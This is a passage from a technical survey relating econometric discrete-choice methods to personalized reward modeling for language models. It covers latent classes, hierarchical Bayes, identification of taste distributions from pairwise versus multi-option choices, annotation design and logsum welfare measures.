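A developer who can't tell which class a user belongs to may want one policy for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it by regret, which is the reward a class loses because it gets the shared policy instead of its own best one:

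regret_k(π) = average reward of class k under its own policy − average reward of class k under π

The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In an example with two classes, the larger class makes up 80 percent of users. The larger class gets a reward of 10 from its best policy, and the smaller class gets a reward of 4 from its own.

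| Shared policy | Reward, larger class | Reward, smaller class | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 7 |

Maximizing average reward selects P, and minimax regret selects Q. An earlier method by Chakraborty and colleagues maximizes the reward of the worst-off class and would select R.

To find the policy, the algorithm starts by giving every class equal weight. It then repeatedly trains for a short time with weighted DPO, measures each class's regret, and increases the weight of classes with high regret. On the poll data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model and 3.54 for picking one of the class policies at random. On the personality data, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, a much smaller improvement over a single DPO model.

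These regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by the class policies, so they are only as good as the classes EM found. The rule also compares the size of rewards across classes, which choices alone don't separate from the noise in those choices. If the smaller class chose four times as consistently, its estimated rewards would be four times as large, and the rule would select R instead of Q.

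### How marketing researchers estimate one person's tastes

Classes are too coarse for a company that wants to send each household a suitable coupon, but a household's own choices are rarely enough to estimate its tastes. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, write that survey respondents often tire after 15 to 20 questions, and that purchase histories with more than 20 observations are rare for most products.

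Hierarchical Bayes solves this problem by learning about each person partly from everyone else. It assumes, like a mixed logit, that people's weights follow a distribution in the population, often a normal one with mean μ and covariance Σ. The analyst estimates that distribution and each person's weights together. For person n,

P(b_n | choices) ∝ Normal(b_n; μ, Σ) · L(i₁ | C₁, b_n) · … · L(i_T | C_T, b_n)

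The first factor pulls the estimate toward the population mean, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an annotator picks the funny answer with probability σ(b), where b has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the population.

| Funny answers picked | Estimate of b from this annotator alone | Most probable b with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| 40 of 50 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| 5 of 5 | Infinite | 1.18 |

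The pull weakens as the person makes more choices. It would also be weaker if tastes varied more. With a standard deviation of 2, for example, the estimate in the last row would be 2.13. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) points out that the method is equivalent to a regression that penalizes departures from the population mean. It argues that every method for estimating individual tastes from sparse data shrinks toward something shared. A latent class model also does this, because a person's estimated weights are an average of the classes' weights.

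### Personalized reward models

A personalized reward model has the same two levels. It learns a shared component from many users, then adds a short description of each one. The PRISM dataset has a similar shortage of individual data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) dropped users with fewer than six conversations, and the remaining 1,287 averaged six each.

In 2024 Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL). An encoder network takes a user's past comparisons and produces a normal distribution over z, a short list of numbers describing the user. The reward model takes z as an input along with the prompt and answer. Developers train both networks to minimize

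loss = −E_z[ Σ log σ( r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z) ) ] + KL( q(z | choices) ‖ p(z) )

where q is the encoder's distribution, p is a fixed distribution for all users, and KL measures how far apart they are. The second term is a form of shrinkage, since it keeps a user's description near the common distribution unless the comparisons justify moving it. Unlike hierarchical Bayes, VPL doesn't estimate each person's tastes separately. The encoder learns a shortcut from comparisons to z, and the numbers in z have no fixed meaning such as price sensitivity.

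*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* explains how LoRe, a low-rank model, builds the shared reward functions that each user weights differently. A frozen language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, e, and a shared matrix V turns them into K rewards. User u's score is then

r_u = eᵀ V w_u

If d is 4,000 and K is 8, personalizing the model for a new user means estimating 8 weights instead of 4,000. LoRe and PReF, the 2025 reward factorization method, both find these weights by running an optimization on the user's comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* replaces that optimization with an encoder that produces the weights in one pass.

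Prototype models are closer to latent classes. PAL, another method from 2024, describes users through a few shared prototypes. *P-GenRM* (2026) forms its initial prototypes by running k-means on users' estimated preferences, and uses prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback.

Two recent methods apply Bayes' rule more directly. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) fits a mixture of normal distributions to earlier users' weights. This combines latent classes with hierarchical Bayes, because each component has its own mean and spread. After every choice by a new user, the method updates both the probability of each component and the weights within it. It also selects the next pair of answers, and will show a worse pair if the user's choice is expected to improve later answers.

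*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) updates a prior over reward weights that can't be negative and must add up to one. The prior is centered on equal weights, so the estimate for a user with few comparisons is pulled toward an even balance of the rewards rather than toward what people typically want. Because the weights can't be negative, the model can't represent a user who dislikes a quality that one of the rewards favors.

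| Method | Description of a user | How it handles a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class logit | Probability of each class | Bayes' rule |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Distribution over weights | Bayes' rule, starting from the population |
| VPL | Distribution over hidden numbers | Encoder |
| LoRe and PReF | Weights on shared rewards | Optimization |
| *Online LLM Personalization* | Mixture of distributions over weights | Bayes' rule after each choice |

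### Results on new users

The newer methods have not clearly overtaken VPL. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, each with about 2.8 million trainable parameters, on three datasets of recurring users. Each method picked the best of 64 generated texts, and the paper measured how closely that pick matched a reference text. VPL did best of the four. The paper's own method, which uses a person's history and needs no comparisons from them, did about as well. Overlap with a reference text is an indirect measure of whether a user would prefer the answer.

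Adapting to a new user can also make a reward model worse. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) simulated five users, each a different weighting of ten existing reward models, and gave each method 50 comparisons per user. Its own model, which combines a small number of specialized reward models for each input, improved the most. An ordinary mixture of specialized models and MiCRo, a published method, both got worse. With so few comparisons, a flexible model can fit the noise in a user's choices, a problem that shrinkage is meant to prevent.

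Personalization could help only a little in the same experiment, since a single reward model shared by all five users already averaged 92.4 percent. That average was high partly because the test pairs compared each user's highest-ranked answers with their lowest-ranked ones. Simulated users whose tastes are weighted sums of known rewards are also an easy case for methods that assume that structure.

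### Who cites the econometric work

Researchers seem to have developed personalized reward models with this structure largely without drawing on marketing research. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) groups VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF into one family of low-dimensional models, and the oldest it lists is from 2024. It traces the choice probability to Bradley and Terry and to Luce.

Class-based methods have closer ties to econometrics. Chidambaram and colleagues cite Train's textbook and econometric work on the mixed logit, but not Kamakura and Russell or Greene and Hensher. Aouad and colleagues cite Train for the EM algorithm, and Imai and colleagues mention latent classes as a way to represent distinct segments of a population. Economists have overlooked neighboring fields too. When Greene and Hensher presented the latent class logit to transport researchers, the one earlier application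 to choices among several options that they named was from 1994, five years after Kamakura and Russell's.

### AllotNet and its planted population

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites all of this work, including Allenby and Rossi. It models how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be divided. The model has eight "experts", each a set of weights on 15 features of each option, including seven ethical criteria. A network called the gate sets how much each expert counts based on the participant's context, such as language, country and time taken to decide.

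Nowak describes the gate as a latent class model with membership predicted from personal characteristics. However, a latent class model averages the classes' choice probabilities, while AllotNet averages their utilities and then computes one probability. Suppose a participant has an 80 percent chance of belonging to a class with a utility gap of 3 between two options, and a 20 percent chance of belonging to one with a gap of −3. The latent class model gives a 77 percent probability that the participant will pick the first option. AllotNet's formula gives an average gap of 1.8 and a probability of 86 percent. AllotNet assigns the same tastes to everyone with the same context, so it is a conditional logit whose weights depend on context.

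Data on real choices don't include people's true tastes, so Nowak tested AllotNet on a simulated population with eight built-in moral types. He trained it on 93 million choices without giving it the types. It ranked the seven criteria in the order built into the simulation and passed all 16 checks he had set in advance, although he acknowledges that two of them are weaker than their titles suggest. Its grouping of participants matched the true types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

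The test favored the model in two ways. AllotNet had eight experts for eight types, so it did not have to discover the number of types. The simulated types also differed in behavior such as how often they skipped questions, which the gate used as an input. Real moral types may not differ in these ways, and the gate does not infer a participant's type from the options they picked. Nowak has not trained the model on real data. The planned study will be far smaller than the simulation, and he has registered a hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit as the comparison method.

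### Latent classes in language models' own choices

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether a single language model's choices might also come from a mixture. They had seven models repeatedly compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

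If each item has one score and independent noise, the choice probabilities must satisfy Tversky's order independence. For example, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent, A must beat C at least 70 percent of the time. All seven models' choices violated this rule by more than sampling error in every task, even with prompt wording and item order held fixed.

They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each comparison first draws a component k, which has its own scores θ and its own probability α of choosing at random:

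P(i beats j | k) = α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the car dilemmas had three components. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favored saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Answers from Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, had a single component that resembled the largest human one.

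In the factual tasks, the components seem to reflect confusion more than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth most populous US city, third in population in two components and forty-first in the largest component.

The evidence against a single set of scores is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of components. The mixture had more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and four on city sizes, but it improved predictions little or not at all in those tasks. The highest estimates, at nearly 4.9 components, are close to the limit of five that Chawla and colleagues imposed. In their simulations, the method reliably recovered up to four components but not five. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same patterns. If AI judges do mix several orderings, a latent class model fitted to a single judge's comparisons could find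 several types of annotator.

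## What data can reveal different tastes

Mixed logits, latent class models and most personal reward models infer people's tastes from their choices. Whether they can do this depends on how researchers collect the choices. Some kinds of data look exactly the same whether people disagree sharply or don't care at all, no matter how much data researchers collect.

### Three answers and two groups

Suppose annotators judge three answers that differ only in humor. The serious answer scores −1 for humor, the mild one 0 and the funny one 1. Half the annotators put a weight of 2 on humor and half put a weight of −2, and each chooses according to a logit model. When they compare the funny answer with the mild one, the first group picks the funny answer 88.1 percent of the time and the second group 11.9 percent, so the overall split is 50–50. The other two pairs also split evenly, just as they would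 if nobody cared about humor.

The two situations look different when annotators pick the best of all three.

| Annotators | Serious | Mild | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 on humor | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Weight of −2 on humor | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Both groups together | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| If nobody cared | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The mild answer gets about 12 percent of the picks instead of 33 percent, because it is neither group's favorite.

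A second judgment from the same person also reveals the disagreement, as in the panel data example for the mixed logit. If the noise is independent each time, an annotator picks the funny answer over the mild one both times with probability 0.395, compared with 0.25 if nobody cared about humor.

Three-way choices can make scores less accurate if a developer still fits one score per answer. A single logit fitted to these choices would score the serious and funny answers about 1.3 higher than the mild one, although all three have an average utility of zero. The same logit fitted to the pairs would correctly score them equally. Three-way choices are therefore worth collecting only if the model allows tastes to differ.

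### What pairs leave out

The problem with pairs is more general than an even split. Let f(b) be the distribution of weights on a feature and x the difference between two answers on that feature. The share of people who pick the first answer is

P(1 beats 2) = ∫ σ(bx) f(b) db

Since σ(−bx) = 1 − σ(bx), the choices of a person with weight b and a person with weight −b average to an even split in every pairwise comparison. Replacing them with two indifferent people, or with two who hold stronger opposite views, would not change any pairwise share. A population with 70 percent at weight 2 and 30 percent at weight −2 therefore produces the same pairwise data as one with 40 percent at weight 2 and 60 percent indifferent. In the three-way choice, the mild answer would get 12 percent of the picks from the first population and 25 percent from the second.

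Chidambaram and colleagues use two opposite types to prove that a single pairwise choice from each of infinitely many people does not identify the distribution of tastes. Expanding the logit formulas for small differences between answers shows which part is missing. With E for the average across people,

share picking the first of two answers = 1/2 + x·E[b]/4 − x³·E[b³]/48 + …

share picking the middle of three answers, spaced x apart = 1/3 − x²·E[b²]/9 + …

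Choices between two options reveal only averages of odd powers of the weight b, such as its mean. Calculating how widely tastes vary also requires the average of b², which only the three-way choice reveals.

### The theorem for three or more options

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices can determine the whole distribution of weights in a mixed logit without assuming a particular shape for it. In Chidambaram and colleagues' restatement of the theorem for reward modeling, each person needs to make only one choice, which can be anonymous. The choice sets must have at least three options, whose features vary freely in some region around zero. People's weights must be unrelated to the features of the options they see. The averages of higher powers of the weights must not grow too fast, a condition normal distributions satisfy.

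Earlier results required a feature that varies without limit. Fox and colleagues' result requires only local variation, which is an advantage in theory but can require a lot of data. In the humor example, about 20 three-way choices would make the mild answer's shortfall twice its standard error. If the answers were a tenth as far apart, the mild answer's share would be 32.9 percent, just below 33.3 percent, and reaching the same ratio of shortfall to standard error would take about 46,000 choices.

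The theorem also assumes that each person's choices follow a logit model. If two of the three answers were near-copies, people who liked them would split their picks between the two, and an analyst who assumed independent noise could mistake this for a difference in taste. The theorem further assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general reward models as an open question.

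The condition that tastes be unrelated to the options is easy to break. It fails if annotators write their own prompts, because someone who asks about religion may also have unusual views on what makes a good answer about it. It also fails if a conversation continues from the answer the annotator picked, since later options depend on earlier choices.

### When pairs are enough

Pairwise choices can identify a distribution of tastes if researchers know something about the tastes in advance.

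Suppose that all annotators value accuracy, with a weight of 2, but disagree about humor. They compare a funny answer with a mild one that is one unit less accurate. People who like humor prefer the funny answer by 4 units of utility and pick it 98.2 percent of the time. People who dislike humor pick it half of the time, because their dislike offsets its greater accuracy. Since everyone values accuracy, the opposite tastes for humor don't cancel out in the overall share, which is 74.1 percent rather than the 88.1 percent it would be if nobody cared about humor.

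Economists established this kind of result in the 1990s. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, Ichimura and Thompson (1993) let both the weights and the noise follow an unknown distribution. They show that binary choices do not reveal the scale of utility, which can differ from person to person. Almost any pattern of correlation between the weights can therefore fit the same data, so they advise caution about the correlations that standard models report. Fixing the overall size of everyone's weights does not solve the problem, because people with opposite tastes still cancel each other out.

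They then prove that the distribution is identified if one weight has a known sign and the features vary enough. Their 1998 version relaxes the first requirement. Gautier and Kitamura (2009) explain in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* that everyone's weights only need to lie in the same half of the space of possible weights, which prevents two people from having exactly opposite weights. Researchers don't have to know which half. The usual example is price, since almost nobody prefers to pay more for the same thing. MixDPO also meets the condition, but only by assuming that there are no disagreements like the one about humor.

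Gautier and Kitamura point out that data can contradict the assumption. If everyone liked humor at least slightly, the funnier answer's share would approach 100 percent as the difference in humor grew. In the population that splits 70–30, the share would never exceed 70 percent.

The other requirement is harder to meet with texts. In both papers, features must be able to take any value, however large or small, which rules out yes-or-no features and scores from 1 to 10. Ichimura and Thompson add that an analyst cannot include two features along with their product. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) notes that stronger assumptions about extreme tastes can replace some of this variation in the features.

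Even then, the distribution of tastes is difficult to estimate. Gautier and Kitamura show that very different distributions can produce almost the same choice probabilities, so a small sampling error can become a large error in the estimated distribution. Their estimator controls this error by smoothing the result.

### The correlated probit

The results so far apply to models that describe answers by their features. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a probit model without features, in which each answer has its own average utility and any two answers' utilities can be correlated across people. They prove that for any such model with three or more answers, infinitely many others fit all the pairwise choices equally well. For example, when all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 regardless of the correlations.

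Picks from sets of three remove the ambiguity. Combined with pairwise choices, they give the probability of every ranking:

P(A above B above C) = P(B beats C) − P(B is picked from all three)

In the humor example, with the mild answer as B, this is 0.5 − 0.117 = 0.383. Choices among three answers depend only on the differences between their utilities, and two differences determine the third, so the distribution of utilities can be drawn as a bell-shaped hill over a plane. The six possible rankings divide the plane into six wedges, and the shares of the hill over these wedges determine the hill's center and shape, up to scale. With more than three answers, estimates from different sets of three can be put on a common scale when the sets share a pair.

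For n answers and a permitted error of ε, the number of observed rankings their algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to n²/ε². No method can do much better, because the number of observations that include each pair of answers must grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε². The guarantee also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three answers. Three answers have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. We can therefore use the result to see how the data requirement grows, but not to estimate how many choices a real study would need.

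Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model one person's ranking of four options and tested how well it predicted the same person's choice between two others. On simulated data with equal average utilities and random correlations, the probit trained on sets of three was right 67 percent of the time. The logit and the probit trained on pairs were right about half the time.

The gains on real data were much smaller. The researchers ran 16 tests on ratings of films and jokes and on rankings of sushi. The probit trained on sets of three beat the one trained on pairs in every test, by one to five percentage points, but it beat an ordinary logit in only one test, by two points. Most of what the models could predict came from some options being more popular than others. The estimated correlations were still sensible. People who liked *Kill Bill: Vol. 1* tended to like *Vol. 2*, while fans of *Memento*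 tended not to like *Pearl Harbor*. The correlations also changed the choice of the best two-item sushi menu. The logit picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people, while the probit picked tuna and sea urchin.

Many people rate the same film, but few annotators judge the same chatbot answer. In most reward modeling, developers therefore can't estimate a separate set of correlations for every answer and would have to compute them from features.

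### Linking judgments by the same person

Developers can also keep pairwise comparisons and record which ones came from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one person would identify that person's weights. The result requires at least as many different pairs as features and assumes that the person's exact choice probability for each pair is known, but few annotators would make as many comparisons as this calls for.

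Learning the distribution across a population takes far fewer judgments per person. If each person judges two pairs that differ by x₁ and x₂ on a feature, expanding the logit formula for small differences gives

P(first answer wins both) = 1/4 + (x₁ + x₂)·E[b]/8 + x₁x₂·E[b²]/16 + …

The average of b² is missing from single judgments but appears once two judgments are linked. Later terms contain the higher even powers of b.

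In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use linked judgments to improve DPO. They want to train one policy for everyone on the average reward across types of people. They argue that a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices, and prove that, under weak assumptions, only weighted averages do. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type fails this test because adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change its choices but can change which type is worst off.

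Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous pairwise choices cannot reveal how answers rank by average reward. DPO instead ranks answers by Borda count, which depends on the mix of answers being compared. To see how often the mix matters, they estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often options appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

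Their correction uses the variance across people of the reward gap between two answers. No standard estimator can recover this variance from anonymous choices, but linked judgments provide an estimate:

variance ≈ ( P(same person picks the answer twice) − P(picks it once)² ) / σ′(average gap)²

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Annotators don't actually have to see a pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a network on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then ask it about the same question twice. If h is the reward gap implied by the policy and V is the estimated variance, the corrected probability that an answer wins is

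σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic curve. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the theory recommends 1.

The approximation is most accurate when people differ only a little. In the humor example, the variance formula gives (0.395 − 0.25)/0.0625 = 2.3, while the true variance is 4. In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three types of people, ordinary DPO favored a compromise, although answers on either side of it had higher average rewards. The corrected version favored those answers instead, and more clearly when α was larger than the theory recommends.

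Repeated judgments of a single pair can reveal that tastes differ, but not how much an intense minority stands to lose. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people gained 1 from an answer and 30 percent lost 10. If each person judged the pair twice, 37 percent would pick that answer both times, compared with 26 percent if everyone had the same tastes. But the figure would still be 37 percent if the minority lost 100. Measuring the loss would take comparisons in which the minority's choices are less certain, such as those with milder versions of the same answer.

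### Keeping only unanimous judgments

Shirali and colleagues found a way to recover the average exactly, given a judgment of every pair from every type of person. For a logit chooser, σ(d)/σ(−d) = exp(d), where d is the reward gap. If one person of each type judges a pair independently, multiplying these ratios gives

P(all pick the first) / P(all pick the second) = exp( d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K )

The logarithm of these odds is K times the average reward gap, so a developer can discard every pair the types disagree on and train with DPO on the rest, multiplying the policy's log ratios by K.

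Learning only from unanimous judgments can waste almost all the data. Suppose a panel of ten people contains seven who gain 1 from an answer and three who lose 10. The panel would be unanimous in about one of every 10,000 judgments, and in those it would almost always reject the answer, which is correct. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any loss function that depends on the answers only through the policy's and reference model's probabilities must ignore every disagreement if it is to recover the best policy. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and using the average to relabel the comparisons.

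The researchers tested the unanimity method by relabeling Anthropic's data with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for DPO and from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for a reward model. However, the researchers sampled the three types' judgments of each pair repeatedly until all three agreed. This kept every pair but required many more judgments than the ordinary version, so the experiment does not show that the method is a good use of an annotation budget.

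### Different tastes or no preference

An even split can also mean that many annotators had no preference and picked an answer only because they had to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three quantities for each question: the average direction of preference, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. They assume that people without a preference pick at random.

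Anonymous pairwise choices identify only the average direction of preference. A 50–50 split could come from noise, opposing camps, or a population with no preference at all. A 70–30 split is nearly as ambiguous, since up to 60 percent of the responses could be forced choices by people with no preference.

Asking the same person twice identifies the lasting disagreement. If we code the two possible picks as +1 and −1, and measure lasting disagreement as the variance of people's average responses, then

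lasting disagreement = 2 × ( rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person changes answer )

In the humor example, two people comparing the funny and mild answers disagree 50 percent of the time, and one person changes answer 21 percent of the time, so the value is 0.58. It would be 0 if nobody had a preference and 1 if everyone had a firm view and the camps were equal. A "no preference" button can distinguish a weak preference from none, which repeated questions cannot do, and both are needed to identify all three quantities.

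Saravanan and colleagues match each case to a different response. A developer might average out noise, personalize the model when disagreement lasts, and collect more information when people have no preference. In simulations built to match the theory, only data with both repeats and abstentions was enough to identify the right response reliably. With the values in their simulations, their formal guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated judgments and 36,000 single ones for 95 percent confidence about one question. The simulations used at most 64 repeats and 512 single judgments per question, but in practice a developer would still have to pool similar questions.

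The repeat method assumes that the noise in the two judgments is independent. An annotator who remembers the first pick and sticks to it will seem to have a firm taste. Leaving more time between the repeats should help, but opinions can change in the meantime.

People can disagree consistently without differing in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, so repeating the questions would show a lasting disagreement, but the right remedy may be clearer instructions rather than a personal reward model.

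Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on decades of research showing that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In their analysis of two data sets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The reversals show that inconsistent annotators affect the results, but not that the verdicts are better without them, since some of those annotators may have had good reason to consider the questions close calls.

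### How stated-choice surveys are designed

Economists have long designed stated-choice surveys with these problems in mind. In these surveys, people say which option they would choose in hypothetical situations. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, consider this a more promising way to learn a population's preferences than observing real choices. A real choice shows only that a person liked the chosen option at least as much as the others on offer. With a survey, researchers can ask the same person about many choice sets, including ones that don't occur in real life.

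The researcher also decides how the options differ. In a road survey, one route might be faster, more expensive and less crowded in one question, and slower and cheaper in the next. Varying the attributes separately lets the researcher estimate a weight for each. Many surveys let people choose none of the options, because a forced choice between two trains can't show that a traveler would rather stay at home.

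An opt-out could be especially useful in reward modeling, because it turns a pair into a three-way choice. Suppose annotators compare the serious and funny answers and can also choose "neither", which has a utility of zero for everyone. "Neither" then takes the place of the mild answer, and annotators choose it 12 percent of the time if the two groups disagree about humor, or 33 percent if nobody cares. "Neither" differs from "no preference", which an annotator might choose when both answers are excellent.

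The main weakness of stated choices is that people may not do what they say, a problem known as hypothetical bias. One cause, according to Manski and Mullahy, is that survey questions usually leave out information people would have when making the real choice, so respondents can only predict what they would choose. Annotators face a similar problem when they judge medical advice without being ill or knowing who asked for it.

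Manski's remedy, asking people for the probability that they would choose each option, could also reveal differences in taste. In the humor example, half of annotators would report an 88 percent chance of picking the funny answer and half would report 12 percent, so the two groups would be visible even if the data were anonymous and covered only one pair. The method depends on people being able to judge their own probabilities.

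### What PRISM and Community Alignment record

Some preference data sets now have several of the features these methods need. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduce Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compare it with PRISM, which they call the most diverse open data set before theirs.

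| Feature | Stated-choice survey | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the person choosing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data per person | 16 choices in Greene and Hensher's road survey | Median of 6 conversations | Median of 26 conversations |
| Options per question | Set by the researcher | Up to 4 | 4 |
| Source of differences between options | Attributes varied by design | Answers from 21 language models | Answers generated together to reflect diverse values |

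In both data sets, people chose among more than two options and each person's choices are linked, so researchers can use both of the main methods for identifying tastes. In Community Alignment, at least ten people also judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can compare people on the same question. Annotators explained their choices in 44 percent of cases, and these explanations might show when two people understood a question differently.

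The last row of the table matters because no method can estimate a taste for a quality that all the answers share. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but the data can't show this difference if every reply is secular.

To find out how common the problem is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely within each country, along two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values: traditional versus secular, and security versus self-expression. Nearly all of the models' English answers were secular and favored self-expression. On average, a set of four answers sampled independently from one model included a traditional answer only 15 percent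 of the time. Drawing answers from many models did not solve the problem, because the models gave similar answers.

Their solution is close to a survey designer's. They asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of answer sets that included a traditional one to 60 percent. Training methods then learned all four kinds of values better than they did from PRISM's original answers. A survey designer would go further and vary each quality separately. If a model always makes its traditional answers longer, for example, researchers can't tell from the data whether people prefer tradition or length.

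Zhang and colleagues do not list repeated questions or an opt-out among the design features of Community Alignment. Adding both for a small sample of annotators would help separate lasting tastes from noise and forced choices.

Analysts can also lose information after collecting it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) converts 3,144 of Community Alignment's four-way choices into 9,432 pairs for part of its analysis, by matching each chosen answer with the three rejected ones. The pairs make it easy to count how often chosen answers have some quality, but a reward model trained on them can estimate preferences incorrectly, as it would in Xu and colleagues' experiment. In the humor example, the mild answer would lose 79 percent of its converted comparisons with the funny one, although annotators who saw only those two answers would pick each half the time.

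## From choices to welfare

Economists use a fitted choice model to estimate how much better or worse off people would be if their options changed. They calculate the expected utility of the best option open to each person, before and after the change, and then convert the difference to money. The first step has an exact mathematical counterpart in reward maximization, but the conversion to money has none.

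### The logsum in utility and in money

A person who picks the best option receives the largest of the utilities Vⱼ + εⱼ. If the noises are independent Gumbel draws, the probability that all of these utilities fall below a number t is

Πⱼ exp(−exp(−(t − Vⱼ))) = exp(−exp(−(t − I))), where I = log Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

The best utility therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by I. Its average is I plus 0.577, and the constant cancels when we compare two situations. Economists call I the logsum. A small improvement in one option raises the logsum by the size of the improvement times the probability of choosing that option.

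To express a change in money, the analyst divides it by α, the marginal utility of income, which is the utility that an extra dollar brings. In a model with prices, α is the weight on cost with its sign reversed:

gain in money = (1/α) · [ log Σ exp(Vⱼ after) − log Σ exp(Vⱼ before) ]

Economists usually credit this formula to Rosen and Small's *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models* (1981). Rosen and Small wrote that their field had little general work on measuring welfare when people choose among separate options. But transport researchers had used the logsum to evaluate projects since at least 1969, according to *The logsum as an evaluation measure* (de Jong, Daly and colleagues, 2005).

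Suppose commuters choose between a 30-minute car trip that costs $5 and a 50-minute bus trip that costs $2. The fitted weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.4 per dollar. The bus company then cuts its trip to 40 minutes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the car | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Utility of the bus | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Share taking the bus | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| Logsum | −2.702 | −2.397 |

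The logsum rises by 0.305, and dividing by 0.4 gives a gain of $0.76 per commuter per trip. A rougher calculation gives the same answer. Ten minutes are worth $1.25 (0.5/0.4). The 55.0 percent who already took the bus gain the full amount, and the 11.8 percent who switch gain about half of it on average.

The commuters' willingness to pay for each minute saved is 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 cents. This ratio does not depend on the arbitrary scale of utility. Doubling all utilities along with the noise would change the weights to −0.10 and −0.8 but leave the ratio the same. The dollar value of the faster bus would also stay the same, because the gain in expected utility and α would both double.

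De Jong and colleagues applied the logsum to a proposed high-speed rail link between four Dutch cities and estimated travelers' gains at €44 million to €56 million a year, depending on how they converted utility into money. The usual method, which multiplies time savings by a standard value of time, gave €24 million when it counted only time on the train and €58 million when it also counted time getting to and from stations. The logsum formula assumes that an extra euro is worth the same to a traveler before and after the change. This is more reasonable for a train fare than for a large part of someone's income. If the weight on price varies across people, as it can in a mixed logit, the analyst must convert each person's gain into money before averaging.

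The logsum also treats the noise as a real benefit. This is correct if the noise stands for things the analyst cannot see, such as an errand that makes the car more useful that day. If the noise consists of mistakes, the predicted choices are the same, but commuters receive only the systematic utility of the option they pick, and the expected benefit is Σ P(i)·Vᵢ. The faster bus is then worth $0.89, because those who switch gain the full $1.75 by which the bus now beats the car.

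### The value of a trained policy

The usual goal of policy training is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For the best policy, the log ratio of an answer is r/β − log Z, and substituting this into the goal gives

E[r] − β · E[ r/β − log Z ] = β log Z = β log Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

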